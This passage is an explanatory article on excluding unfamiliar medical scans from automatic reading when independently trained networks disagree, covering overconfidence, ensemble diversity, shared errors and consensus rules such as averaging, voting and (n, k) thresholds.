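# Excluding unfamiliar medical scans by disagreement among independently trained networks

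## Unfamiliar scans and the option to abstain

A neural network that reads medical scans is a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by running it on thousands of scans that have already been diagnosed and adjusting the weights until its outputs match the diagnoses. On new scans from the same hospital, the trained network can perform about as well as a radiologist. It often does worse on scans from a different hospital, make of scanner or kind of patient, and its output may give no sign of the problem.

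One proposed safeguard is to train several networks separately for the same diagnostic task and run every incoming scan through all of them. When the networks disagree, the scan is withheld from automatic reading and a doctor reads it instead. The reasoning is that training pushes all the networks towards the same answers on familiar scans but does not make them agree on scans unlike those in the training data.

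### Why a classifier always gives an answer

Most diagnostic networks are classifiers. For each scan, a classifier computes one raw score per class, the classes being a list of diagnoses that the developers fixed before training. A formula with the name softmax then turns the scores into class probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

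A network that sorts brain MRI scans into "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy" gives each class a score, then converts the two scores into probabilities using only the difference between them. Scores of 10 and 7 give probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and so do scores of −7 and −10. Even if two very low scores meant that the scan resembled neither class, the probabilities would not show it. The network has no "neither" class, so the two probabilities add up to 100% even for an MRI of the heart.

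Many chest X-ray networks give each finding a separate yes-or-no probability, so a film can score low on all of them. That result still amounts to a diagnosis of a clear chest.

A forced answer on a strange input can do harm because the network often gives one class a high probability instead of splitting the probability about evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the formula, which turns a small lead in the scores into a large lead in probability. This problem is usually called overconfidence, which means that the probabilities are well above the share of answers that are right.

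*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a theoretical reason for this, which covers the large family of networks whose output is made up of linear pieces. As the values of almost any input are multiplied by an ever larger number, the input eventually stays within a single linear piece. There, the gap between the scores grows with the multiplier, and softmax pushes one class towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum, but it shows that the design of these networks does not itself make confidence fall with distance from the training data.

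Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability, though too high in absolute terms, tended to be lower on misread and unfamiliar inputs than on correctly read ones, so it could still be used to rank them. On medical images, even this ranking can be wrong. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify the instrument in video frames of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled a frame "grasper", the mean probability was 79% on familiar footage and 94% on footage of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which used different instruments.

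Newer systems that take an image and a written question have the same weakness. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, asked seven such models yes-or-no questions about medical images. Mean confidence was 0.87 with the right image, 0.79 with a black square in its place, and 0.90 with an unrelated scan, although accuracy fell from 76% with the right image to 56% with the unrelated scan.

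### Kinds of unfamiliar scan

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, define the in-distribution as the joint distribution of images and labels that the training data represent, meaning which kinds of image occur and which diagnoses go with them. An unfamiliar scan is one from outside this distribution, technically called out-of-distribution (OOD). Scans can be OOD in several ways, with different consequences.

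A change of scanner or protocol alters how the image looks but not the medical question. Gutbrod and colleagues created such a case by withholding every scan from one Siemens model while training a network to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing. A change of patient population has a similar effect because the patients' anatomy differs, as when a network trained on adults receives a child's chest X-ray. In both cases the correct diagnosis is still among those the network can give, and it may well give it.

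A new disease is worse, because neither of the network's possible answers may be right. If a brain scan with stroke damage reaches the Alzheimer's network, neither answer describes what is wrong with the patient. A network can also receive wrong inputs, which should never have reached it. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical-AI company VUNO, describes how software for photographs of the retina can be given pictures of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, and still report a probability of eye disease.

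Researchers also sort OOD scans by how unfamiliar they are. Broadly, near-OOD scans are slightly unfamiliar, such as the same organ on another scanner, while far-OOD scans are very unfamiliar, showing another organ or another kind of image. But usage varies. Gutbrod and colleagues reserve "near-OOD" for changes big enough to make the classification unreliable, such as stroke or a brain tumour, and call a mere change of scanner "covariate-shifted in-distribution". *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses "near-OOD" for classes in the same dataset that the developers left out of training. Readers therefore need to know which scans a "near-OOD" detection rate covers before they can interpret it.

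The distance largely determines how hard detection is. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VUNO's filters, which were trained on many kinds of non-retinal pictures, separated retinal photographs from everything else with an AUROC of 1.000. Gutbrod and colleagues tried the harder problem, using only the top class probability of a network without such training. On near-OOD images, the average AUROC over their three benchmarks was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Far-OOD images were not reliably easy either. The AUROC was about 0.8 for tissue slides and brain MRI, but 0.33 for the surgical video, where the network tended to give far-OOD images higher probabilities than familiar ones.

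Detecting unfamiliar scans is a different task from detecting wrong answers, which is called failure detection. A network can read a scan from a new machine correctly and misread an ordinary one. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two tasks as separate problems from the start.

### What a change of hospital costs

Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network to distinguish pneumonia from normal chests on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China. Without further training, they tested it on images from the COVID-19 Radiography database, which they describe as coming from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still identified 99.4% of the pneumonias, but it classified only 59.4% of the normal films as normal and the rest as pneumonia. The AUROC was still 0.949, so the network mostly scored pneumonia films above normal ones, but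 its cut-off was wrong for the new films.

The size of that fall should be interpreted cautiously. The 97.9% came from a training schedule that the team tuned to this one dataset after its standard schedule proved unstable; a uniform rule gave 92.5%. The Radiography database also includes scans from the Guangzhou collection, so part of the test was probably less unfamiliar than it appears, and the 99.4% may overstate performance. The team's skin-lesion network also did badly. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% on the Vienna data to 65.2% on the Barcelona data, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

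The classic demonstration dates from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on films from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and tested them at home and away. In three of five comparisons the network did significantly worse away. The network with the best home result, trained on both sources, had an AUROC of 0.931 at home and 0.815 in Indiana. (Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the second figure could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885.)

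The study explains why. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule that ranked films purely by hospital of origin reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of the films from either place. Metal markers that technicians put in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency-department films from ward films without error, and the team later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

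The team then varied the strength of the shortcut directly. When 5% of the training films from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on test films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on films from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana. The score at the training hospitals improved because the network had learned the shortcut. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on several networks, since all of them can learn the same shortcut from the same films.

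Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the problem persists, though more unevenly. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard network designs on one large American collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. The AUROC fell by roughly 7 to 13 points, though the test set from the first collection had only 202 X-rays. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. A common correction, which rescales the probabilities to fit data from the first collection, raised that confidence further.

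Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested networks trained on NIH films on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The average AUROC rose on the Hanoi images, probably because their reference labels were cleaner. On the Stanford images, the networks' ranking of scans mostly held, but the cut-offs failed. One network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs on NIH images and 0.8% on Stanford images. An unfamiliar source is therefore a reason to suspect the readings, but not proof that they are wrong.

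### Ensembles, abstention and coverage

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that, for collapsed lung, the design that scored higher at the home hospital scored lower at the other one. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes the general problem as underspecification, meaning that training can arrive at several solutions that do equally well on familiar data but fail in very different ways on unfamiliar data. This is a problem for someone who has to pick one network, but the differences might be informative to someone who keeps several.

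An ensemble is a group of networks, called members, trained separately for the same task. A developer combines or compares their outputs. When the members disagree about a scan, the system can abstain, giving no automatic answer and passing the scan to a person or another process. A team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, has applied ensembles to Alzheimer's disease on MRI.

Suppose an ensemble of five networks receives 100 scans, and its majority answer is right on 80 of them. Without abstention, accuracy is 80%. Suppose the system instead answers only when all five networks agree, which happens on 70 scans, and the shared answer is right on 65 of those. Coverage, the share of scans the system answers, is then 70%. Retained accuracy, the accuracy on those scans, is 65 out of 70, or about 93%. The majority answer was right on 15 of the 30 excluded scans and wrong on the other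 15, and a doctor now has to read all 30. Five errors remain among the scans the system answers, and on each of them all five networks gave the same wrong answer.

Retained accuracy and coverage mean little unless they are reported together. A system can reach high retained accuracy by giving answers for very few scans, and excluding 30 scans at random would reduce coverage by the same amount while leaving accuracy at about 80%. Real gains can be modest. Chapagai and colleagues selected findings by the confidence of a single network rather than an ensemble. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that the network flagged were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, which is still too high to leave any findings to the network alone.

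The case for filtering by disagreement rests on two claims. The first is that disagreement marks unfamiliar scans. Suppose 20 of the 100 scans came from a scanner absent from the training data, and the 30 exclusions include 16 of those 20 and 14 of the other 80. Disagreement would then be a fairly good but wasteful detector of scans from the new machine. The second claim is that the system's readings of the remaining scans can be trusted, which does not follow even if the detector is good. In this example, four scans from the new machine remain. If the networks all misread three of them in the same way, the system is right on only one of the four, even though its accuracy across all the retained scans is 93%.

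## Why separately trained networks disagree on unfamiliar scans

Training software first sets a network's weights to random values. It then feeds in the training scans a few at a time, in random order. After each batch, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and it stops when the error is low. A modern network usually has more weights than there are training scans, so many combinations of weights reach a low error, and the random starting values partly determine which one a training run finds. These combinations all give nearly the same answers on scans like those in the training data, but they may disagree on other scans.

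A toy network with two weights shows how starting values can survive training. The network multiplies the brightness of one brain region by the first weight and the brightness of a strip at the edge of the image by the second, then adds the results to get a score. On scans from the hospital's own scanner, the strip is always black, with a brightness of zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to the brightness it multiplies, so the first weight reaches the value that fits the diagnoses and the second keeps its starting value. Two such networks, whose second weights started at 0.8 and −0.6, give identical scores on every scan from the old machine. If a new machine renders the strip grey, with a brightness of 0.5, their scores for the same scan differ by 0.7 because of their starting weights, not because of anything about the patient.

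Many developers also use weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. In the toy case it would shrink both leftover weights to zero, and the two networks would agree on the new machine's scans without having learned anything about them.

In a real network, chance mostly affects which features of the image the answer depends on. Suppose the Alzheimer's patients in a training set have both a shrunken hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, and enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. A network can fit the diagnoses by using either sign. A patient with hydrocephalus, in which excess fluid swells the ventricles, may have enlarged ventricles without a shrunken hippocampus, and networks that rely on different signs will then give different answers. But if the ventricles are much easier to learn from, every network will use them and classify this patient's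 scan as Alzheimer's disease.

### Deep ensembles and the loss landscape

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained about five networks of the same design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and averaged their probabilities. Bagging, an older technique, trains each network on a random resample of the data, which contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made their results worse. The random starting weights and data order already made the networks differ enough, and each network did better with all the data.

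Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As they averaged the predictions of more networks, the probabilities for the letters spread more evenly over the ten digits, which is the behaviour a filter needs. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so an unfamiliar image that resembles a familiar class can get a unanimous answer. Adding networks brought diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

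Three years later, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated in *Deep Ensembles* why random starts work so well. They described training as moving downhill on a loss landscape, where each point is a combination of weights and the height is the training error. They asked whether runs from different starting points end up in the same valley. To compare two networks, they measured the share of test images that the networks labelled differently. Snapshots from a single training run gave very similar labels, even when their weights had moved some way apart, while networks from different starts gave much less similar ones.

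The gap was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. A measure of how far the members' probabilities diverged was 0.384 for separately started networks, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for variants made by adding a simple kind of random noise to one network's weights. They also found a winding path between two low-error settings of the weights along which the error stayed low but the networks' answers changed, so networks with low error on familiar images can still give different answers.

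Varying only the starting weights made the networks differ more than varying only the order of the training data, and varying both made them differ the most.

### How much the disagreement adds

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still explains deep ensembles by their separate valleys, but it attaches cautions to their reputation as the gold standard. The most relevant criticism for a disagreement filter comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

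An ensemble can be unsure in two ways. Its members may disagree, as when one gives a diagnosis 90% and another gives it 10%, or each member may be unsure by itself, as when both give it 50%. The average is 50% in both cases. The usual argument for ensembles is that disagreement rises on unfamiliar images by more than the members' individual uncertainty would predict. Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 ensembles trained on everyday photographs. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images, but when they compared images on which the members were equally unsure on average, it was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

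Disagreement on new images therefore rose along with the individual networks' uncertainty, so a single network's confidence might give much of the same warning. Abe and colleagues also found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and improved on mostly the same images. Disagreement can still be useful, since it did rise on unfamiliar data, but any test of a disagreement filter should compare it with a single network's confidence. Their unfamiliar images were blurred or came from another collection, and showed the same classes as the training data. This is closer to a change of scanner than to a new disease, for which the result might differ.

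In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) also found that disagreement shrinks as networks get wider, even when their accuracy stays the same. He hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself, so two wide networks give similar outputs, as two large ensembles would. Lower disagreement did not always make detection worse. Among networks trained on digits, the wider ones had lower disagreement scores throughout but were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. A developer who switches to larger networks would at least have to choose a new disagreement threshold.

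### Degrees of independence

To save computation, developers can let the members of an ensemble share most of their weights and give each only a few of its own, but some of these ensembles behave almost like a single network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a popular design of this kind with four members trained on digits. The members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, whereas separately trained networks did.

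Separately trained networks are least independent when they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, because they share a design, training scans and labelling mistakes.

Training the networks on different splits of the data adds a little disagreement. Many medical ensembles come from five-fold cross-validation, in which developers divide the scans into five equal parts and train five networks, each on a different four. Any two networks therefore share three of their four parts, or 75% of their training data. The remaining quarter usually comes from the same hospitals, and all five networks will be exposed to any shortcut that appears throughout the collection.

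An experiment by Abe and colleagues gives little reason to expect a network with a different architecture, or design, to avoid the original design's mistakes. They grouped networks by accuracy, using 137 trained on one photograph collection and 78 trained on another, then combined four at random from each group. On unfamiliar images, the mixed ensembles were no more accurate than their accuracy on familiar images predicted, which was also true of single networks. The experiment measured accuracy, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

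Training networks on different data increases their disagreement on unfamiliar scans the most. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary classifier with versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so the members differ in data, training goal and design. A medical version would train each member at a different hospital. If a metal marker reveals the diagnosis at one hospital but not at another, only the first hospital's network can learn to rely on it. However, each network would also be unfamiliar with the other hospital's scans, so the two may disagree about scans that one of them classifies accurately. This ranking is partly inferred, because the experiments behind it measured different things.

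### Errors that all the members share

A simple model shows why the degree of independence matters more than the number of members. Suppose that a cause common to all members, such as a shortcut or a disease missing from the training data, makes every one of them wrong with probability $s$. When that cause is absent, each member errs independently with probability $q$. The probability that all $n$ members are wrong is then

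$$P(\text{all wrong}) = s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the total can't fall below the first. With two possible diagnoses, members that are all wrong also agree with each other, so a rule that keeps scans with unanimous diagnoses keeps every such error. In the table, $s$ is 4% and $q$ is 20%.

| Members | All wrong | All right | Excluded | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
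| 1 | 23.2% | 76.8% | 0% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 31.5% | 64.5% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 10.3% | 85.7% | 72.0% |

In this model, each network is wrong on 23.2% of scans. If all the errors were independent, five networks would be wrong together on 0.07% of scans, but the true figure is about 60 times higher.

The last column shows that retained accuracy falls beyond three members, because each added member makes strict unanimity exclude more correctly read scans while all the shared errors remain. Real ensembles should lose correct scans more slowly, since independent mistakes tend to occur on the same difficult scans, and a rule that allows one member to disagree would lose even fewer. But no rule based on disagreement can remove an error that every member makes with the same confidence.

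Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that networks often share errors even on familiar images. If two networks each classify 90% of images correctly among ten classes, and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about 19% of images. The separately started networks in the study disagreed less than unrelated errors would imply. Unanimous errors also occur in medical practice, including on head CT.

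The value of $s$ also depends on the scans. It could be close to zero at the hospital that supplied the training data and much higher at another, where a developer can't measure it without scans that someone has already diagnosed. New random starts don't lower $s$, so to reduce it the developer has to change something the members have in common.

### Training members to disagree

Another approach is to make members disagree deliberately, on the right scans. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, do this with a batch of undiagnosed scans from the place where the system will run. The batch contains both familiar and unfamiliar scans, and nobody has to know which are which. The method works as follows:

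1. Start from a network that already performs well on the diagnosed training scans.
2. Make a copy for each member and pick a different diagnosis for each copy, say "pneumonia" for the first and "normal" for the second.
3. Label every scan in the new batch with that copy's diagnosis, whatever it shows.
4. Train each copy further on the original scans with their correct labels and the new batch with its invented one.
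5. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of familiar, diagnosed scans is at its peak.

Step 5 provides the "regularized" part. A familiar scan with a false label resembles many correctly labelled training scans, which pull the network towards the right answer, so the network learns the false label late. An unfamiliar scan resembles few correctly labelled scans, so the network learns its invented label early. If training stops between these two points, the copies agree on familiar scans and each gives its own invented label to unfamiliar ones. Țifrea and colleagues proved that such a stopping point exists for a small network and neatly clustered data, but they rely on experiments for real images.

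They trained on five classes of everyday photographs and treated five others as new. An ordinary five-member ensemble separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.80, while an ensemble of three networks trained with their method reached 0.89. On a collection of medical tests with chest X-rays and retinal photographs, their method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method.

The medical results vary widely around their average. With films from the NIH collection as the familiar data, the method detected X-rays from a second collection with an AUROC of 0.94. For NIH films showing diseases left out of training, it scored 0.46, and a version that needs more computation scored 0.50, both about as good as guessing. In the medical tests, the method was also scored on the same batch it had trained on. Half of that batch was unfamiliar, a far higher share than most clinics would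 see. On everyday photographs, fresh images gave about the same results as the training batch, so reusing the batch may have helped the method less than the high share of unfamiliar scans did.

The method has limited uses because a hospital must first collect a batch of scans from its own machines, including at least a few of the unfamiliar kind. It would therefore miss the first patient with a new disease. Țifrea and colleagues say the method does not suit real-time detection, and they imagine a hospital that retrains the networks every week.

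The method can also be too sensitive. The version that requires more computation achieved an AUROC of 0.91 in separating two photograph collections that were meant to be equivalent. A filter this sensitive might exclude every scan from a new machine, including those the network reads correctly. Țifrea and colleagues acknowledge that users may not want this.

### Members built from one pretrained network

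Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge general dataset, and adapt it to their task. This undermines the mechanism behind deep ensembles, because all the members begin with the same weights. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) notes that methods which vary the starting weights cannot do so in a network that is already trained, and proposes adding variety during a short period of further training instead.

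Networks that share most of their layers can disagree very little, even on unfamiliar images. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) froze all but the last two layers of a pretrained network, then trained those two layers five times with different random choices. The five resulting networks gave an average of 1.05 different answers per image on familiar photographs, 1.09 on slightly corrupted ones and 1.31 on photographs of plants from outside the training classes. A rule that excluded images only when the networks disagreed would have kept most of the unfamiliar ones. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same problem with remote-sensing images when only the final classifying layers are trained. Networks that receive the same frozen features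 and labels can learn similar rules even when their weights differ.

Rubinstein and colleagues' remedy needs no unfamiliar images, because it rewards members for disagreeing on the training images that the ensemble finds hardest. In the version that best detected new classes, the members gave an average of 1.36 different answers on familiar photographs and 4.68 on the unfamiliar plants. In the version that best detected corrupted images, they gave five different answers on practically every image, familiar or not. A score based on their probabilities could still rank the corrupted images as less familiar, but a rule that counts votes would have excluded practically every image. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) pushes members apart more gently, by making them differ over the classes they consider less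 likely. Comparable measurements for medical foundation models are hard to find, so it is still uncertain how much disagreement shrinks on scans.

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), a Google team describes a system for classifying photographs of skin conditions, with 26 common conditions treated as familiar and 199 rare ones as unfamiliar. The team trained its networks on some of the rare conditions as examples of what to exclude, then tested them on 65 others. Because the networks were pretrained, only their final layers started from random values, and the team expected this to make the networks less varied. It therefore trained 40 networks with four kinds of pretraining and two training goals, and used a search procedure to choose the best five. When the team grouped the 40 by how often they disagreed, the main split was between networks whose pretraining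 included skin images and those pretrained only on everyday photographs.

The search chose three networks of the second kind and two of the first. This mixed ensemble detected rare conditions with an AUROC of 0.830, only 1.4 points above the 0.816 of the best five-member ensemble with a single kind of pretraining. The latter's members averaged 0.794 on their own. To catch 95% of the rare conditions, the mixed ensemble would still have set aside 61% of the common ones. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, also compared systems using a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a needless abstention. The new system had a lower total penalty than their baseline at every setting they tried.

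Each member of this ensemble estimated the probability that a case was a rare condition, and the system averaged the five estimates rather than filtering cases by disagreement. The gain shows that varied pretraining can make members' errors less alike, but it does not show how well their disagreement alone would have found the rare cases.

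## Rules for deciding which scans to keep

The Google dermatology ensemble averaged its members' outputs and ignored how much they differed. Other systems count votes, use the least confident member's output or measure the spread of the outputs. All of these are consensus rules, which turn the members' outputs into a decision to keep or exclude a scan. One reasonable rule can keep a scan that another excludes.

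Suppose ten networks classify a brain MRI. Nine give Alzheimer's disease a probability of 0.97, but the tenth gives it 0.30 and so classifies the scan as healthy.

### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule averages the members' probabilities for each class and keeps the scan if the highest average exceeds a threshold $t$. If $p_{ic}$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to class $c$, and there are $n$ members, then

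$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ic}, \qquad \text{keep if } \max_c \bar p_c > t$$

For the ten networks above, the average for Alzheimer's disease is (9 × 0.97 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.903. This is above a threshold of 0.9, so the rule would keep the scan and report Alzheimer's disease.

Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, used this rule at Mass General Brigham, with ten networks and a threshold of 0.9. They reasoned that the networks' outputs on an unfamiliar scan are more or less random, so the average ends up near 0.5. An average above 0.90 does not require every network to agree, since the average of 0.903 above includes a network that favours the other diagnosis. They are therefore not quite right to write in a table caption that such an average means each model "unanimously agrees".

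How many dissenters can a high average hide? A dissenter, meaning a member that favours a different class from the ensemble's, gives the ensemble's class less than 0.5. Every other member gives it at most 1. With $d$ dissenters, the average is therefore below $1 - d/2n$, and it can exceed $t$ only if

$$d < 2n(1-t)$$

With ten members and a threshold of 0.9, $d$ must be less than 2, so a scan can be kept with one dissenter but never with two. That dissenter can even be nearly certain of the other diagnosis, provided the remaining nine are more certain still. With five members, the same threshold guarantees that every kept scan has a unanimous diagnosis, because $d$ must be less than 1. Ten members would need a threshold of 0.95 for that guarantee.

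Lower thresholds allow far more disagreement. Giannantonio, Alperovich and colleagues (2023), in *Intra-operative Brain Tumor Detection with Deep Learning-Optimized Hyperspectral Imaging*, trained ten networks to tell tumour from healthy tissue in images taken during brain surgery. They marked an area "unknown" if the networks' average score for it fell below 0.7, and also tried 0.8. An area can pass with up to five networks dissenting at 0.7 and up to three at 0.8, so at 0.7 an evenly split vote could still label tissue as tumour. The 0.7 threshold marked as unknown most areas of tissue types the networks had never seen, but the team judged this by eye, on images from only five patients.

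Averaging can also be too strict. If all ten networks assign Alzheimer's disease a probability of 0.85, they agree completely, but a threshold of 0.9 on the average probability excludes the scan.

### Counting votes

A vote count uses only each member's top class. If $v_c$ members choose class $c$, the system keeps the scan when $\max_c v_c \ge m$, where $m$ is the required number of votes. Setting $m = n$ means all members must agree. The members split 9 to 1 on the running example, so the system keeps the scan if $m = 9$ but excludes it if $m = 10$.

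Votes ignore how confident each network is. If ten networks all give a class a probability of 0.51, they are unanimous, but a slight drop to 0.49 in one of them ends the unanimity. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) makes this criticism of a related measure, the share of pairs of networks that choose different classes, which understates how far the outputs diverge because it rises only when a network's top class changes. It does, however, measure disagreement about the decision itself. Votes are also less affected by overconfidence, because pushing a network's two probabilities towards 0 and 1 changes the average but not the class it chooses.

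The main cost of unanimity is lost coverage. Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández, in *Herds of Dumb Models*, built eight groups of 16 small networks with randomly varied designs, and trained each network on a fifth of a collection of everyday photographs. Each group could name a class or answer "I don't know", and the system named a class only if all eight groups named the same one. The results for 300 familiar photographs and 300 from a collection with different class labels were:

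| | Familiar, labelled correctly | Familiar, labelled wrongly | Unfamiliar, given a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group (average) | 176 | 3 | 43 |
| All eight groups | 134 | 0 | 15 |

The full vote removed about two-thirds of the unfamiliar photographs that a single group had accepted, along with about a quarter of the familiar ones that the group had labelled correctly. The team inspected the 15 unfamiliar photographs that still passed and counted only four as real mistakes, because both collections contain things like vehicles. But the system gave a label to fewer than half of the familiar photographs, and Mc Guire and colleagues concede that it rejects too many to be practical.

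### The (n, k) rule

Salman and Liu (2019), in *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks*, combined the vote with a confidence threshold. Their rule finds the lowest probability that any network gives to each class, picks the class with the highest minimum, and keeps the image if that minimum exceeds the threshold $p_t$. In one example, three networks all read a handwritten digit as an 8, but one was less sure than the others. The rule accepted the digit only at thresholds below 0.712.

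Much of the benefit came from the threshold rather than from requiring the networks to agree. At $p_t = 0.99$, one of the three networks alone kept 2,935 of 10,000 digits and misread nine of them. The three together kept 2,851 and misread three. Requiring agreement removed six errors but also discarded 78 correct answers.

A minimum over all members gives every member a veto, so one erratic network can exclude a scan that the others read easily. Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus-based Interpretable Deep Neural Networks with Application to Mortality Prediction*, relaxed the rule to require only $k$ of the $n$ members. For each class, they take the minimum among the $k$ highest probabilities, which is simply the $k$-th highest. Writing it as $p_{(k),c}$, the rule is

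$$\text{keep if } \max_c p_{(k),c} > p_t$$

In the running example, the minimum outputs under the (10, 10) rule are 0.30 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.03 for healthy. The higher of these is 0.30, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes the scan. The (10, 9) rule drops the lowest output for each class, which raises the minimum for Alzheimer's disease to 0.97, so it keeps the scan. It would keep the scan no matter how strongly the tenth network's output favored the opposite diagnosis.

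Salman and colleagues advise setting $k$ to $n$ or $n-1$ and $p_t$ to 0.5 or more. With a lower threshold, the formula would no longer require the networks to agree. At 0.2, for instance, the (10, 10) formula would keep the running example even though one network disagrees with the others.

The rule was tested on hospital records, not scans. Five networks predicted whether intensive-care patients with a history of heart attack would die within a year, and each was right on 73% to 77% of the test records. At low thresholds, requiring all five to agree gave an accuracy of about 86% on the 67% of records that the rule kept. Requiring only four to agree, the (5, 4) rule, gave 81% on 88%. The ensemble was therefore right on only about 65% of the extra records that the (5, 4) rule kept, which is worse than any single network did overall, so disagreement by a single network was a useful warning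 on this dataset.

The (5, 5) rule also rejected most inputs made of random values. These are much easier to reject than images from a new scanner, which still look like brains.

### Scores for the spread of outputs

A disagreement score is a number that rises as the members' outputs diverge, and the system excludes scans whose score is above a threshold. The most direct one is the predictive variance, the average squared distance of the members' probabilities from their mean. For two classes, with $p_i$ as member $i$'s probability of disease,

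$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

For the running example it is 0.040, nearly all of it due to the dissenter.

Other scores use entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Many systems compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(\bar p)$, and exclude scans where it is high. With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. It depends only on the higher of the two averages, so this rule is equivalent to the averaging rule. With more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other diagnoses.

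Mutual information separates disagreement from the members' own doubt. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual members from the entropy of their average:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used this quantity to choose which examples to label, picking those on which the plausible versions of a model "disagree about the outcome the most". *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the quantity is high only when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual predictions are confident.

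Two ensembles can both average 0.5 but have very different mutual information. If all ten members give 0.5, the average and each member have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If five members give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is about 0.71 bits. The next table gives the results for four sets of outputs, with both entropy-based scores in bits.

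| Ten probabilities of Alzheimer's disease | Average | Votes | (10, 10) minimum | (10, 9) minimum | Variance | Entropy of average | Mutual information |
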